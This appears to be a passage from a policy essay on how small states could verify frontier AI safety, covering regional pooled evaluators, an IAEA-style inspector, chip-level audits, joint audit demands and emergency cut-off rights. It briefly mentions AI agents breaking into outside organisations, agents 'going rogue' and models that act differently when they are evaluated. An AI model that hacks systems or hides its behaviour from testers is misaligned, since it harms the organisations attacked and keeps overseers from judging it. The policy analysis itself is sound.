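The shared GPUs proposed at Bridgetown would let such a team test openly available models as often as it liked. They would help much less with closed models, because those run on the developer's computers and testers query them through the developer's interface. Testing closed models requires paid access and competent staff. A region with little money should probably hire testers before it buys many chips, which also lose value quickly.

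Regional aviation safety bodies have small budgets. East Africa's CASSOA, for example, had $2.2 million a year when it had five members. By the cost estimates of Brundage and colleagues, that would pay for three to seven of the most basic outside audits of an AI developer, with nothing left for salaries. A regional body with this budget could check chatbots in local languages every year, but it could not keep up with developers' claims about cyberattacks.

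Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, which might pay for more shared verification. Companies could also contribute, but that would be awkward. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety", and also that it needed to spread faster in the Global South (allAfrica). A company that wants faster adoption shouldn't choose the staff or set the budget of a body that may have to advise against a purchase.

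The regional aviation bodies have struggled with late payments, mismatched rules and staff shortages, yet ICAO still considers pooling the most practical option for most small Pacific states. The case for pooling is at least as strong in AI, where a ministry may need a machine-learning specialist for only a few weeks a year. But the countries with experienced evaluators have few to lend.

### An "IAEA for AI"

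The most ambitious design is a central body that inspects developers anywhere. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, once compared his agency's inspections to those of a lift company, saying that a sign that the building's owner had checked the lift wouldn't be as credible. Such a body would appeal to a small state because the findings would come from people who work for neither the developer nor the developer's government.

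Belfield defends an agency that would grow out of existing cooperation. National institutes would first run evaluations and develop the Network. Governments would agree on safeguards at their AI summits, then monitor compliance, and later try out inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, the agency would spread the benefits of the technology and watch for its misuse. States would join to get advanced chips. Belfield accepts that this could take decades.

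The argument depends on AI's physical requirements. Training the largest models takes huge buildings, a great deal of electricity and chips that few companies can make, so an inspector would need to watch only five to ten developers. Many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three producers, compared with six to 59 for the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list. On Belfield's figures, AI should be easier to control at the source than nuclear technology.

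Inspectors might check data centres without learning what runs there. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't return a solution in time, it may be in use for a training project the company hasn't declared. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use.

Trager and colleagues doubt that the IAEA is the right model. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, its inspectors verify the declarations of countries without nuclear weapons. This arrangement was possible because the great powers had a common interest in stopping others from getting the bomb. Inspectors of frontier AI would have to spend most of their time in the United States and China, which have no similar interest in opening their own companies to each other. Like the IAEA, the inspectors would presumably report violations to the UN Security Council,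 where both countries hold a veto.

The other objection is secrecy. To judge whether a model is safe, inspectors may need to know how the company trained it, and they could easily pass that knowledge on. Trager and colleagues note that states are believed to have used the IAEA to obtain technical secrets. This is one reason they would leave inspections to the developers' own governments. A central body would also need excellent security against hackers. When Belfield wrote, in September 2024, no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute.

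The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of inspection. Counting chips and sending them puzzles could detect a secret training project without revealing trade secrets. But the agents that broke into outside organisations in 2026 came from well-known developers, so a perfect register of chips wouldn't have revealed the danger. Tests that might reveal it need the access that companies and governments are most reluctant to give. Even access to a model's weights and training logs wouldn't solve evaluation awareness, as Rost argues.

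Belfield acknowledges that the case also weakens if developers learn to train strong models with less computing power or across many small sites. And running a finished model takes far less equipment than training one, so this kind of control would not stop someone from running a stolen or downloadable model.

Influence over a shared verification body would be harder to divide than its cost. Britain gave its institute about $65 million in 2025. If ICAO's 193 members split a budget of that size equally, each would pay about $340,000, roughly the price of one basic audit, and a fairer scale would charge poor countries much less. On influence, the IAEA reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues suggest something similar for AI to keep powerful states in the system, which would give a country like Barbados a vote but less influence than those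 states.

Aviation and nuclear power offer no direct precedent for a central judge of safety, since governments have kept decisions about aircraft and reactors for themselves. Governments would give up less authority to a central evaluator that published findings and left the decisions to each state.

### Where AI differs from aircraft and reactors

AI would create some difficulties for any of these arrangements. The most basic is that the standards will keep changing. In 2023 Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ training calculations as an example of a threshold above which a model should need a licence. A year later Belfield described 10²⁶, a hundred times more, as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. A government that had passed a model law with the lower threshold in 2023 could have been regulating dozens of ordinary products by the end of 2024.

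Audits are slow compared with model development. ICAO carried out 20 audit activities in 2025. At that rate, each member would get one about every ten years, while developers replace their leading models within months. This weakens the case for certifying governments most. A visiting team can judge the quality of a regulator's laws and its staff retention, which change slowly, but not whether the regulator can still assess the newest models. Recognised institutes and regional teams can at least repeat a test whenever a new version comes out.

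The concentration of developers in two countries would matter less if the two were friendly. Few countries build large airliners either, but American and European authorities use each other's certificates and occasionally catch each other's mistakes. The two leading AI powers are drawing apart (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, while the World Internet Conference report calls for a system centred on the UN. A small state that joins one camp's arrangement may get good evidence about that camp's models but very little about the other's.

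Much of the evidence will stay secret. The IAEA faces the same problem because governments give it intelligence about other countries' nuclear programmes. It limits who may see the material, makes staff sign confidentiality agreements and lets a government brief the director general in private. Trager and colleagues think an AI body could borrow these methods, and could even adopt a standard on one state's recommendation without hearing the technical reasons for it. They expect such a standard to persuade fewer people, and a country already suspicious of the great powers would see it as an order.

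Aviation also learned from its crashes. Investigators publish the cause of each one and can compare the number of accidents with the number of flights. For AI, the World Internet Conference puts reported incidents at about 400 in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. But these figures mix security failures with complaints about privacy and transparency, and they grow as more people use AI and more journalists write about it. There is also no measure of AI use comparable to the number of flights, so nobody can turn the figures into an accident rate. An auditor of governments therefore can't test whether countries with better oversight have fewer AI accidents, as researchers tried to do for aviation using ICAO's scores.

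Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become politically possible only after a crisis. The 737 MAX case lends this some support, since regulators tightened their checks only after two crashes. Reporting near misses, as Guterres suggests, is a less harmful way to learn. It is also the part of his framework that governments could begin without agreeing on how to test a model, since a first report need only record what happened, when, and with which version.

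### Market access as leverage

A developer needs a reason to cooperate. French President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit by video that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris call on AI security before they get access to markets. France belongs to a market that no large developer wants to lose, but most of the states at Bridgetown do not.

Suppose a developer makes $1 million a year in profit from each of ten small governments, and opening its models and records to one outside audit would cost it $3 million a year.

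| What the governments demand | Developer's profit | Cost of audits | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government demands an audit | $1 million | $3 million | Leaves that country |
| Ten governments accept one shared audit | $10 million | $3 million | Stays |
| Ten governments each demand their own | $10 million | $30 million | Leaves all ten |

The ten governments gain leverage only if they agree on one audit, and in this example four would be enough to leave the developer a profit. This is the best argument for regional pools apart from the one about languages, because a body that already writes common test questions for its members could also write a common clause for their contracts.

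Real companies consider more than this year's profit. A developer may refuse a cheap audit for ten small states because it fears that fifty others will ask for the same, or accept an expensive one to enter a growing market before its rivals. It could also offer one of the ten a large discount to abandon the joint demand. Countries that control exports of weapons technology guard against similar tactics by agreeing not to undercut a member that refuses a sale, as Trager and colleagues describe. A buyers' version would commit each government not to buy a product that another member had refused on safety grounds, at least until the members had discussed it.

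Governments can also reward openness instead of threatening a ban. In a tender for a clinic chatbot, they could give extra points to a supplier that lets an evaluator of their choice see its test records. No company has to leave the market, and competing suppliers have a reason to offer more access. This approach is also less likely to provoke the developer's home government, which matters to small countries that have seen the EU threatened with tariffs. It works only where several suppliers could do the job.

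Mottley, by contrast, said that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She also said her government should be able to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency: "It has to be a condition of the sale" (allAfrica). This resembles the right to ground an aircraft, which Singapore and Malaysia used in 2019 without knowing what was wrong with the 737 MAX.

A small state could probably get the right to cut off its use of a model without help from other states, because the developer gives up little until that right is used. Barbados could route its ministries' use of a model through its own system and close the connection there, without waiting for the developer to act. The contract would need to let it stop paying when it does so. It would also need a way to run its clinics without the model, or no minister would dare to cut it off. The right is worth much more to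 a government that can recognize an emergency because it keeps its own record of harmful answers and hears promptly about faults elsewhere.

It would not protect the bank, which an attacker or a runaway agent could still reach from abroad. American lawmakers have sought a stronger power that would let their government quickly order a dangerous AI tool turned off, according to Nationnews' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Such an order could stop an agent running on an American developer's own servers, but it might also cut off a clinic in Bridgetown without warning, and Washington would make the decision. To get compensation, Barbados would have to trace the attack to a particular company's model and then find a court with power over that company's money.
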